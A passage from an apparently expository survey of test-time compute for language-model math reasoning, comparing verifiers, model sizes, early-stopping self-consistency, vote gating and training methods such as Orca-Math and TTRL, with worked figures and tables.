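Montgomery and colleagues then gave both kinds of verifier the same total budget for AIME 2025, and used the pessimistic rule with Heimdall as well. The hybrid rules with the small verifier were ahead of Heimdall by 6.1% at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5% at 10¹⁶. Heimdall did best with two checks per solution, and with that setting it overtook the hybrid rules at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. By the operation counts above, that is enough for about 34 solutions with scores, or eight or nine solutions with two written checks each.

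The largest reported advantage for the hybrid rules, 15.3%, comes from a comparison at equal running time, with a limit of 13.8 minutes on one H100. By the reported timings, that allows roughly 16 scored solutions, but only two solutions with two written checks each, and often neither of the two is correct. At 15.7 minutes, which allows about four solutions with written checks, the advantage was 2.8%. At 22.5 minutes, the generative verifier was ahead.

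Verifiers that guide a solution step by step can also save computation by checking less often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that a strong 7-billion-parameter math model reached about 88% on MATH-500 with a check every three steps. Checking every step took about four times the computation and gave slightly lower accuracy. A weaker model did better on MATH-500 with frequent checks.

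*Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget among checks that need little compute and checks that need more, but it tests this on one fixed answer per question, so its results do not show whether voting or verifying is better.

### Many samples from a small model or one answer from a large one?

In Bay and Yearick's GSM8K data, the limit of majority voting with Llama-3-8B was 87% accuracy, while Llama-3-70B got 93% with a single sample. One answer from the larger model takes about as much computation as nine from the smaller one, but no number of votes from the smaller model would match the larger model's accuracy. If a small model's limit is high enough, though, a few votes may reach the same accuracy as a larger model with less computation.

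Two 2024 studies found conditions in which a small model did better than a larger one. One of them, *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues), tested models of several sizes on GSM8K and MATH-500, using a verifier to weight the votes. On small budgets, many samples from a small model did best. As the budget grew, the small models leveled off and larger ones overtook them. For the Pythia family of open models on GSM8K, the fitted curve implies that a tenfold increase in computation should go mostly into model size, with a model about seven times as large generating only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

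Wu and colleagues also compared two math models, Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, and concluded that the smaller one reached similar accuracy with about half the computation. This result appears to depend on leaving the 34-billion-parameter verifier out of the count. With a weighted vote on MATH-500, they list 1.00 × 10¹⁵ operations for 256 solutions by the 7B model, which scored 45.5%, and 1.21 × 10¹⁵ for 64 solutions by the 34B model, which scored 46.7%. Both figures work out to about 279 tokens per solution if only the generator is counted. If the verifier reads each token once, the totals become about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ and 2.4 × 10¹⁵, and the larger model is more accurate with less computation.

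In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) included the compute used to train the generator. They compared a small version of PaLM 2, which either revised its answers or searched for solutions with a process verifier, with a model about 14 times as large that gave one greedy answer per problem. Because the larger model takes more compute to train and to run, the small model was allowed to use the difference for extra computation per problem.

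How much it may spend depends on R, the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it saw in training. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter and token, compared with 2 for generating. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal computation per problem before the totals are equal. For M = 14, that gives 258 times at R = 0.16, 63 times at R = 0.79 and 16 times at R = 22, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested. A user choosing between two finished models does not pay for their training, so the multiple is simply 14.

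On MATH-500, the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when R, the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens seen in training, was low. The larger model generally did better when R was high or on the hardest problems, where extra computation helped the small model very little. A popular model generates far more tokens than it saw in training, so its R is high and the case most favorable to the small model does not apply to it.

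Newer tests count more of the resources that models use. Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, counting both arithmetic and the movement of data from memory, which is heavy for long chains of reasoning. When they counted only arithmetic, taking many samples from small models seemed the most efficient way to reach high accuracy. With memory included, it was better to move to a larger model first, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then take more samples. Choosing models this way cut the resources needed for the same accuracy by up to a factor of three. For another family of reasoning models, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

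Their sampling results measure coverage, which probably overstates how well small models do with many samples, since a real vote or verifier would miss some of the rare correct answers. The case for the larger model may therefore be stronger than their results suggest.

Wunderlich and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU-Pro, counting both arithmetic and memory transfers. At equal computation, the best set-up with the smaller model was about 13% less accurate than a single answer from the larger one. This result agrees with the AIME results, although MMLU-Pro is not a math test.

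### Costs outside the budget

The comparisons at equal computation all leave out the computation used to train the verifier. This omission matters less the more problems the verifier will judge. Singhi and colleagues' training data began with 120,000 written checks by GPT-4o. In their comparison with voting, the verifier writes up to 8,192 checks per problem. At that rate, it would write 120,000 checks in about 15 problems, although each takes less computation than a check by GPT-4o. Montgomery and colleagues collected 320,000 solutions to train a verifier that takes very little computation to run. The same number of solutions would provide 32 samples for each of 10,000 problems. A company that answers millions of questions can ignore the computation used for training, but someone with a few hundred problems would do better to use a plain vote or an existing verifier.

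Snell and colleagues also left out the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty. Their small model used a different strategy for each of five difficulty levels, which they assigned by sampling 2,048 solutions per problem and checking them against the answer key. That is about eight times the largest budget in their comparison with the larger model. Some of those samples could also serve as candidate solutions, but a user without the answer key would need another way to judge difficulty.

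Their larger model also gave only one answer per problem, so they did not compare a few votes from a large model with many from a small one. Sadhukhan and colleagues varied the number of samples for every model size. They found that from 14 billion parameters upward, more samples were a better use of computation than a larger model, until the gains from sampling faded.

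## Can sampling stop early without losing accuracy?

Sampling can often stop early with almost no loss of accuracy, because on many problems the first few solutions show which answer will win the vote. A program can stop sampling a problem once one answer is clearly ahead, move samples from easy problems to hard ones, or skip the vote when a single solution seems good enough. The savings are largest for models that solve most of the problems. These methods usually make the wait longer, and they do not help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

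### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which samples one solution at a time. After each sample, it estimates the chance that the leading answer really is more probable than the runner-up.

The estimate uses only the votes for these two answers, v₁ and v₂. Let θ be the leader's true share of the samples that give either answer. Before any votes, the method treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the votes, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the confidence in the leader is the probability that θ is above one half. For whole numbers of votes, this works out to

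confidence = 1 − [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, v₂)] / 2ⁿ, where n = v₁ + v₂ + 1.

Sampling stops when the confidence exceeds 95%, or after 40 samples. Suppose a model works on the problem about Henry's bike ride and gives the wrong answer 40 once, on its second try:

| Sample | Answer | Votes for 25 and 40 | Confidence in the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 and 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 40 | 1 and 1 | 50% |
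| 3 | 25 | 2 and 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 25 | 3 and 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 25 | 4 and 1 | 89% |
| 6 | 25 | 5 and 1 | 94% |
| 7 | 25 | 6 and 1 | 96% |

The program stops after seven samples and saves the other 33. Without the wrong answer, it would have stopped after four, at 97%.

After two matching answers, the Beta rule gives a confidence of only 88%, so sampling continues. A simpler rule that stops when the leading answer has a certain share of the votes would stop there, because the share is 100%. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the Beta rule was more accurate than the simpler rule at the same average number of samples. They also tried a calculation that includes all the answers, which was about as accurate as the Beta rule but took 100 milliseconds instead of 0.03.

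On average across 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo used 9.2 samples per problem instead of 40 and scored 82.7% either way. Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, used 26.8 samples and scored 31.5% instead of 31.6%.

Even with a 95% threshold, the program can stop on the wrong leader more than 5% of the time, because checking after every sample gives a less probable answer many chances to be ahead by luck. If the correct answer has a probability of 55% and a single wrong answer has 45%, the first four samples are all wrong 4% of the time, and later checks add to that risk. The small average loss suggests that such close problems were rare or that the errors mostly cancelled out.

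### Stopping when a whole batch agrees

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed early-stopping self-consistency in *Escape Sky-High Cost*. The method samples answers in small batches until all the answers in a batch are the same, then returns that answer. If it reaches the sample limit without a unanimous batch, it takes a vote over all the samples. The researchers used batches of five with a limit of 40 samples on GSM8K, and batches of eight with a limit of 64 on MATH.

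For example, if the first batch for the bike ride is 25, 40, 25, 25, 45 and the second is 25 five times, the program stops after ten samples. The chance that a batch of five is unanimous is the sum of pᵢ⁵ over all possible answers, where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If the correct answer has a probability of 90%, the chance of a unanimous batch is 59%, and the program needs about 8.5 samples on average. If the correct answer has a probability of 50% and the errors are spread over many answers, the chance falls to 3%, and the average rises to about 36.

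An answer other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so it fills any given batch of eight at most 0.4% of the time and any batch of five at most 3% of the time. In practice, the method returned the same answer as the full vote on at least 99.6% of GSM8K problems for all three models. Accuracy was therefore almost identical:

| Model and test | Full vote | Early stopping | Average samples | Limit |
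|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 89.29% | 89.29% | 8.0 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 85.69% | 85.67% | 14.7 | 40 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 21.75% | 21.74% | 31.2 | 40 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 60.32% | 60.32% | 42.4 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MATH | 49.97% | 49.96% | 52.4 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 7.68% | 7.68% | 62.5 | 64 |

The paper's headline reductions in sampling, 80.1% on GSM8K and 33.8% on MATH, are for GPT-4. With Llama-2-7B, the reduction was 22% on GSM8K and only 2% on MATH, because the model's answers rarely agreed.

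A smaller fixed vote would give part of the saving without a stopping rule. A fixed vote over about eight GPT-4 samples scored 89.07% on GSM8K, only 0.22 points less than the vote over 40. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a fixed vote with the same average number of samples as early stopping lost 0.87 points. A smaller fixed vote is therefore the fair comparison for a stopping rule, which is more accurate in most of these tests, though usually by less than a point.

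Stopping early can cost more than drawing every sample. Li, Yuan and colleagues put eight worked examples in each GSM8K prompt, and Adaptive-Consistency sends the whole prompt again for every sample. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it cut the text the model generated by 72% but used ten times as many prompt tokens as the fixed vote, which sent one prompt for all 40 samples. Adaptive-Consistency cost $0.0087 per problem, compared with $0.0084 for the fixed vote and $0.0052 for the batch method. With GPT-4, both stopping rules were cheaper than the fixed vote. Prompt caching can now reduce the cost of resending a prompt, but these prompts had just under 500 tokens, too few for the discounts described earlier.

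Newer rules are designed to get more information from each sample. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve a problem once in prose and once as a program, because agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar solutions. Two samples were enough for 78.6% of the tasks, and the method needed 9.3 times fewer samples overall. It falls back on Aggarwal and colleagues' Beta rule for problems where one way of solving works much better than the other. Other rules take the model's confidence into account. The one in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used about 70% less compute than a fixed vote with Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K.

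### Moving samples to the problems that need them

A stopping rule applies to each problem separately, so the total number of samples is not known in advance. Someone with a fixed number of samples for a whole set of problems can instead choose, after each sample, which problem to sample next.

How much this can help depends on how quickly the vote settles on each problem. Feng, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, show that the chance that a vote over x samples misses the most probable answer is at most about

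exp(−mx), where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely answers. They call m the margin. If the probabilities are 64% and 16%, the margin is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16, and about 19 samples bring the bound down to 5%. If they are 36% and 25%, the margin is only 0.01, and it takes about 300.

The error shrinks exponentially on a single problem but much more slowly over a whole test, because a few problems with tiny margins remain undecided. After x samples, the undecided problems are roughly those with a margin below 1/x, which means that √p₁ − √p₂ is below 1/√x. If these small differences are spread evenly across problems, the share of undecided problems is proportional to 1/√x, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

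This is a power law, and Feng and colleagues prove it for several idealized sets of problems. They also found a consistent power law on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, where the error approached the level at which voting stops improving. Results on multiple-choice questions were less regular and sometimes got worse with more samples, as in Chen and colleagues' tests.

If the margins were known, the ideal allocation would give few samples to clear problems, more to close ones, and none to the very closest, because those samples would reduce the error more on other problems. In the idealized case, the error is then inversely proportional to the number of samples, so doubling the samples halves it.

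Real margins are unknown, so the researchers' method, Blend-ASC, estimates them from the votes so far. It ranks all the problems in two ways, with the least certain problem first:

- The first ranking, R₁, uses the confidence from Adaptive-Consistency, which works well with few samples.
- The second, R₂, uses the height of the same Beta curve at θ = ½, multiplied by the number of rival answers. This measure comes from a rule that needs close to the fewest possible samples when the target error is very small, but wastes samples on small budgets.

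At step t of a budget of T samples, the next sample goes to the problem with the lowest value of

(1 − t/T) · R₁ + (t/T) · R₂.

Suppose problem A is first in R₁ and fifth in R₂, while problem B is third in R₁ and first in R₂. A quarter of the way through the budget, A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.5, so A gets the sample because its score is lower. Three quarters of the way through, A scores 4.0 and B scores 1.5, so B gets it. To stop a few problems from using up the budget, the method skips any problem that already has more than 16 times the average number of samples.

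The table shows how many times fewer samples each method needed to match a fixed vote, averaged over six combinations of a model and a test:

| Temperature | Samples in the fixed vote | Adaptive-Consistency | Blend-ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 128 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.0 | 64 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 128 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Most of the saving comes from adapting the number of samples to each problem. Blend-ASC saves only a little more than Adaptive-Consistency when the target is a 64-sample vote, but its advantage is larger when the target is a 128-sample vote. The savings are smaller at the higher temperature, where answers vary more.

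The researchers simulated the votes by drawing repeatedly from 100 stored solutions per problem. These results cover only problems whose most common answer is correct, so they measure how quickly each method finds that answer. On a full test, some samples would go to problems whose most common answer is wrong.

*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested sample allocation on full sets of problems with newer reasoning models, counting the samples needed to reproduce the winners of a 64-sample vote. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, needed 212 samples in total with the PETS method and 681 when each problem got the same number. On GPQA Diamond, the method saved up to 75% of samples.

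That version needs all the problems in advance. For problems that arrive one at a time, Liu, Qu and colleagues take four samples, estimate the problem's difficulty from the pattern of agreement, and then set its sample budget. This saved up to 55% of samples on GPQA Diamond but was less reliable on small tests. On AIME 2025, it needed more samples than equal allocation for two of the five models.

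### Deciding whether to vote at all

Stopping rules save little when only a few samples are planned. With its 95% threshold, Adaptive-Consistency needs at least four samples before it can stop, so it can save at most one sample in a five-sample vote. In such cases it may be better to generate one greedy solution and vote only if that solution looks doubtful.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared one greedy solution with a vote over five samples for two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They tested each model at 16-bit precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, using 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500.

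Every problem falls into one of four groups: both methods are right, both are wrong, only the vote is right, or only the greedy solution is right. Let b be the share of problems that both get right, y the share where the vote corrects a wrong greedy answer, and h the share where it spoils a right one. Greedy accuracy is b + h and voting accuracy is b + y, so

net gain from voting = (b + y) − (b + h) = y − h.

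The results for the eight combinations were:

| Model and test | Greedy | Vote over 5 | Corrected (y) | Spoiled (h) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit, GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% | +4.0 |
| Gemma, 16-bit, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% | +7.0 |
| Gemma, 4-bit, GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% | +2.5 |
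| Qwen, 16-bit, MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | −3.0 |
| Gemma, 16-bit, MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% | +5.5 |
| Gemma, 4-bit, MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | +2.0 |

Voting changed 3% to 10.5% of the answers from correct to incorrect. In one case, the 4-bit Qwen on MATH-500, it spoiled 14 answers and corrected only 8, leaving accuracy 3 points below greedy decoding. If voting were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence that voting makes this model worse.

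When voting spoiled an answer, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes in 80% to 90% of cases, so no answer had a majority. In 42% to 67% of cases, the correct answer was among the samples but lost. Yang and colleagues expect larger votes to spoil fewer answers but did not test this.

A perfect gate would vote only on the problems where the vote corrects the greedy answer. Its accuracy would be b + h + y, exactly h higher than that of always voting. A real gate has to predict whether the vote will correct the answer. The researchers trained simple gates to do this using the model's confidence in its greedy solution and, in most cases, the length and wording of the problem.

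Every problem needs one greedy solution, and each problem sent to the vote needs N − 1 more if the greedy answer counts as one of the N votes. If p is the share of problems sent to the vote, the average number of solutions per problem is

1 + (N − 1)p.

For the 16-bit Qwen, the gate sent 14% of the problems to a five-sample vote. If the greedy solution counts as one of the five, the average was 1 + 4 × 0.14 = 1.56 solutions per problem, 69% fewer than always generating five. The accuracies in the experiment came from five fresh samples in addition to the greedy one, which raises the average to 1 + 5 × 0.14 = 1.70.

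With GSM8K and MATH-500 combined, the gates performed as follows. "Accuracy kept" is the gate's accuracy as a share of the accuracy from always voting, with a 95% confidence interval:

| Model | Sent to the vote | Computation removed | Accuracy kept | Kept by never voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | 14% | 69% | 98.1% (82.5–112.5%) | 95% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | 0.7% | 79% | 98.7% (76.5–120.6%) | 97% |
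| Gemma, 16-bit | 55% | 36% | 98.8% (86.2–112.4%) | 83% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 42% | 46% | 98.5% (77.9–122.0%) | 85% |

The gates removed 36% to 79% of the computation, but their effect on accuracy is very uncertain. The intervals range from a loss of up to about a quarter of the accuracy to a gain. Yang and colleagues also chose each gate's threshold on the same problems they used to test the gate, which biases the results somewhat in the gates' favor.

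The last column, which is derived from the greedy and voting accuracies, shows that the largest savings are not very impressive, because the gate for the 4-bit Qwen almost never triggered voting and always using the greedy answer would have done nearly as well. The gates for Gemma are more useful, since voting clearly helped that model and the gates appear to keep most of the gain. The study did not compare the gates with stopping rules or test larger models.

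### Confident wrong answers and longer waits

Bahuguna found on GPQA Diamond that samples can agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its first four samples all give that answer in 66% of cases, and Adaptive-Consistency then stops and returns it. A full vote over 40 samples would almost certainly return it too, so stopping early loses no accuracy compared with the vote. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore expect Adaptive-Consistency to fail wherever majority voting fails.

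Stopping early can reduce accuracy when a verifier selects the final answer, because sampling may end before the model produces a correct solution. If a model answers a problem correctly 10% of the time, 40 samples will include at least one correct solution 98.5% of the time. But if sampling stops because the first four answers are the same wrong one, the verifier has no correct solution to select.

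The other disadvantage of Adaptive-Consistency is a longer wait, because it has to finish each solution before deciding whether to start another and so can't sample them in parallel. On idle hardware, the 9.2 samples that GPT-3.5-Turbo needed on GSM8K would take about nine times as long as a full vote run in parallel. With the 15,000-token chains of reasoning from the earlier H100 example, the wait would be nearly ten minutes instead of about one.

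Sampling in batches reduces the delay. GPT-4 needed an average of 1.6 batches per problem on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. A gate needs at most two rounds, one for the greedy solution and one for the vote. The delay matters less when there are thousands of problems to solve, because the hardware can work on others in the meantime.

*MARS* (2026) starts all the samples at once, checks their intermediate answers at set points and stops samples before they are finished, which reduces both the amount of text and the waiting time. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) also votes early and drops some samples partway through. Such methods are most useful for reasoning models, whose solutions can be so long that even one unnecessary sample takes a lot of computation.

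## How can a single call match the accuracy of many?

A developer can have the model write many solutions to practice problems during training, instead of sampling many each time the model is used. Training then makes the model more likely to write the good ones on its first try. The developer can identify the good solutions with a stronger model, an answer key or a majority vote. After this training, a single call often comes close to the accuracy that the original model reached with a majority vote, and sometimes exceeds it. In studies that also tested voting on the trained model, voting usually raised accuracy further.

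### One call to Orca-Math

Mitra and colleagues make the most direct case that a single call can match many. Their 7-billion-parameter model, Orca-Math, solved 86.81% of the GSM8K test problems with one greedy solution each. *TinyGSM* reached 81.5% with 48 candidates per problem, and the guided search of Yu and colleagues reached 84.7% with 100. Orca-Math solved about 28 more of the 1,319 problems than the guided search did.

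Orca-Math is Mistral-7B trained further on about 200,000 word problems with solutions by GPT-4-Turbo. Some 36,000 of the problems came from existing collections, including the GSM8K training problems. Language-model agents wrote most of the others. One agent produced about 120,000 by taking solved problems and making each number in turn the unknown. For example, given a problem that asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour (the answer is $10), it wrote one that gives the 50 minutes and the $10 and asks for the hourly rate. Two other agents added another 37,000 by making problems harder; one suggested changes and the other rewrote the text.

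The training had three rounds:

1. Mistral-7B learned to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's solutions.
2. The resulting model wrote four solutions to each of the 200,000 problems, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4 marked a solution as correct if its answer matched GPT-4-Turbo's. Preference training then made the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so.
3. The improved model wrote four new solutions to each problem, and the marking and preference training started again.

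Mitra and colleagues compared two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. If two of the four samples are correct, GPT-4-Turbo's solution makes three correct ones, which gives six pairs with the two wrong ones. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), as for the ranking verifier of Montgomery and colleagues, but r is not the output of a separate verifier. It is

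r = β · log(probability of the solution now / its probability before this round),

with β = 0.3. Before any change, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct solution and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.51. The other method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), needs only a label of good or bad for each solution.

| Training | GSM8K, one greedy solution |
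|---|---|
| One pass through GPT-4-Turbo's solutions | 79.91% |
| Two passes | 81.50% |
| Three passes | 80.44% |
| One pass, then one round of DPO | 84.23% |
| One pass, then one round of KTO | 85.06% |
| One pass, a round of KTO, a round of DPO | 84.91% |
| One pass, two rounds of KTO | 86.87% |

The last figure differs from the abstract's 86.81% by about one test problem. Imitation stopped improving the score after two passes, while two rounds of practice raised it almost 7 points above its level after one pass of imitation.

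When the researchers removed the model's own correct solutions from the training data and kept only GPT-4-Turbo's, accuracy after the second round fell by 2.3 points with both methods. The model therefore benefited from training on correct solutions in its own style.

On about 80,000 problems, all four samples were correct, so there was no wrong solution to compare them with. Mitra and colleagues used wrong solutions to other problems instead. Leaving these problems out barely changed the score after one round of KTO and lowered it by 1.4 points after two. When they were left out of a round of DPO, accuracy fell to 60.7%, from 79.9% at the start of the round.

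### Is the comparison fair?

Mitra and colleagues write that choosing among 100 samples raised a Llama-2 model's accuracy from 38.6% to 71.9%. Their abstract correctly attributes this result to Yu and colleagues, but their introduction cites an unrelated paper on preference training. Yu and colleagues report 38.6% for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with greedy decoding, and 71.9% when an ordinary outcome verifier chooses among 100 complete solutions. A majority vote over 100 samples reached 57.4%, so using the verifier instead added 14.5 points. The 73.7% in Mitra and colleagues' table is the score for the guided search.

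Orca-Math differs from the older systems in several ways at once. *TinyGSM*'s generator is less than a fifth of the size and writes Python programs. Yu and colleagues also used Mistral-7B, but trained it only on the GSM8K training problems. Their generator scored 58.4% with one greedy solution, 72.6% with a vote over 100 and 84.7% with a verifier. Orca-Math scored 79.9% with one greedy solution after training on GPT-4-Turbo's solutions, before any training on its own samples. That first stage therefore accounts for about three quarters of its final advantage over Yu and colleagues' greedy score. A verifier choosing among samples from Orca-Math at that stage might have scored well above 84.7%.

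Mitra and colleagues scored their model only with greedy decoding, so they did not test whether a vote or a verifier would improve the finished model. Extra calls probably could still have improved accuracy. When the model wrote four solutions per training problem for the last round, at least one disagreed with GPT-4-Turbo's answer on nearly half the problems. Orca-Math shows that one call to a well-trained model can match many calls to a less well-trained one, but not that extra calls no longer help.

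### How many problems before the training pays off?

Training is worthwhile if the model later solves enough problems. In model calls, the break-even point is

problems needed = extra calls during training / calls saved per problem.

Training Orca-Math involved two rounds of sampling, with four solutions per round for each of 200,000 problems, or 1.6 million calls in total. A system that writes and scores 100 solutions uses 200 calls per problem. Orca-Math answers with one call, saving 199 per problem, so after about 8,000 problems it has saved as many calls as the sampling used.

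That count leaves out the calls to GPT-4, which marked each of the 1.6 million samples, and to GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote some 200,000 solutions. Including them brings the total to 3.4 million calls and the break-even point to about 17,000 problems. But a verifier also needs training samples, about 750,000 by Cobbe and colleagues' recipe, and subtracting these lowers the break-even point to about 13,000 problems.

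These estimates count a call to GPT-4 the same as a call to a 7-billion-parameter model, which understates the resources Orca-Math required. They also omit the calls that created the problems and the computation for updating the model. A service that answers thousands of math questions a day would quickly make up for all of this by using fewer calls per question. A researcher who wants answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems just once could make 200 calls per problem and use only about 264,000 in total.

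### Training on the majority answer

Orca-Math learned from a stronger model, but a model can also learn from its own solutions, selected by majority vote. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM-540B write 32 solutions to each question in the GSM8K training set, without using the dataset's answers. They then fine-tuned PaLM on every solution that reached the majority answer for its question.

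One example is a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20% tip. Two of three solutions give $108, while the third omits the appetizer and gives $96. Only the two that agree go into the training set.

Some majority answers are wrong, but wrong answers tend to win with fewer votes, so they have less influence on training. A question contributes 32 training examples if all 32 solutions agree, but only eight if the winning answer has eight votes.

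| PaLM-540B on GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, one call was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. Voting still added 8.6 points, half of what it added to the original model. A vote over five samples from the trained model was more accurate than a vote over 32 from the original. The best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the trained model's less varied output.

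Accuracy with one solution rose to only 61.6% when the training examples contained final answers without the written steps. Training on questions from six datasets also raised single-solution accuracy on two math datasets outside the six, from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA and from 79.0% to 82.8% on SVAMP.

Smaller models improved even more than PaLM-540B did when trained on these solutions. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 33.4% for an 8-billion-parameter PaLM and from 29.7% to 57.4% for a 62-billion-parameter version, slightly above the original 540-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

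Labeling the 7,473 training questions with 32 samples each takes about 239,000 calls. Replacing a 32-sample vote with one call saves 31 calls per problem, so the savings offset the labeling calls after about 7,700 problems. In general, when the labeling and the vote it replaces use the same number of samples, the model has to solve about as many new problems as it trained on to offset the labeling. Updating the model takes additional compute.

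### Using the vote as a reward

Huang and colleagues collected the votes once, before training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a new vote each time the model returns to a problem, so the labels can improve along with the model. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what earned it a reward. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise.

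Zuo and colleagues trained on the test problems without using the answers. The table shows single-call accuracy, in percent, before and after this training. AMC is an easier contest run by the organizers of AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
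| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B (reasoning model) | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

After training, a single call to Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate than the original model's 64-sample vote on every benchmark, even though the vote supplied the training labels. On AMC, a single call to the trained 1.5-billion-parameter version beat the original 16-sample vote by more than 20 points. Voting over the trained 7-billion-parameter model's samples improved its scores further.

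Zuo and colleagues explain part of this by noting that a reward can be right even when the majority answer, which serves as the label, is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose ten samples contain one correct answer, two copies of the same wrong answer and seven other wrong answers that all differ. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of zero, so 70% of the rewards are right.

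In the example, however, the only two samples that earn a reward are wrong, so training on this problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The improvement has to come from problems where the vote picks the right answer, and from habits that carry over to the other problems.

Some of those habits may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing at something other than the mathematics, such as finishing its solution or stating the answer in the expected form. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71% of them, and its solutions averaged 624 tokens.

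If the goal is only to answer the test problems, the method takes much more computation than a single majority vote. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024 with 64 samples per problem, so each problem took 5,120 samples instead of the 64 needed for one vote. For MATH-500, each problem took 640. The training makes sense if the model then solves many other problems, which seems possible because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

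The method fails where majority voting fails, and can make the failure worse. When the most common answer is wrong, it earns the reward and its share of the votes grows from round to round, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A correct answer in the minority gets no reward, which is an especially serious problem on complex questions, according to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

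*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. With too few samples, a wrong answer can win the vote by chance, and more cautious updates on close votes limit the damage. The second cause is that the model's most probable answer is wrong. The model's own samples generally cannot reveal this, so the correction has to come from outside. For this reason, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an external tool to check the answers.

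### Reinforcement learning with an answer check

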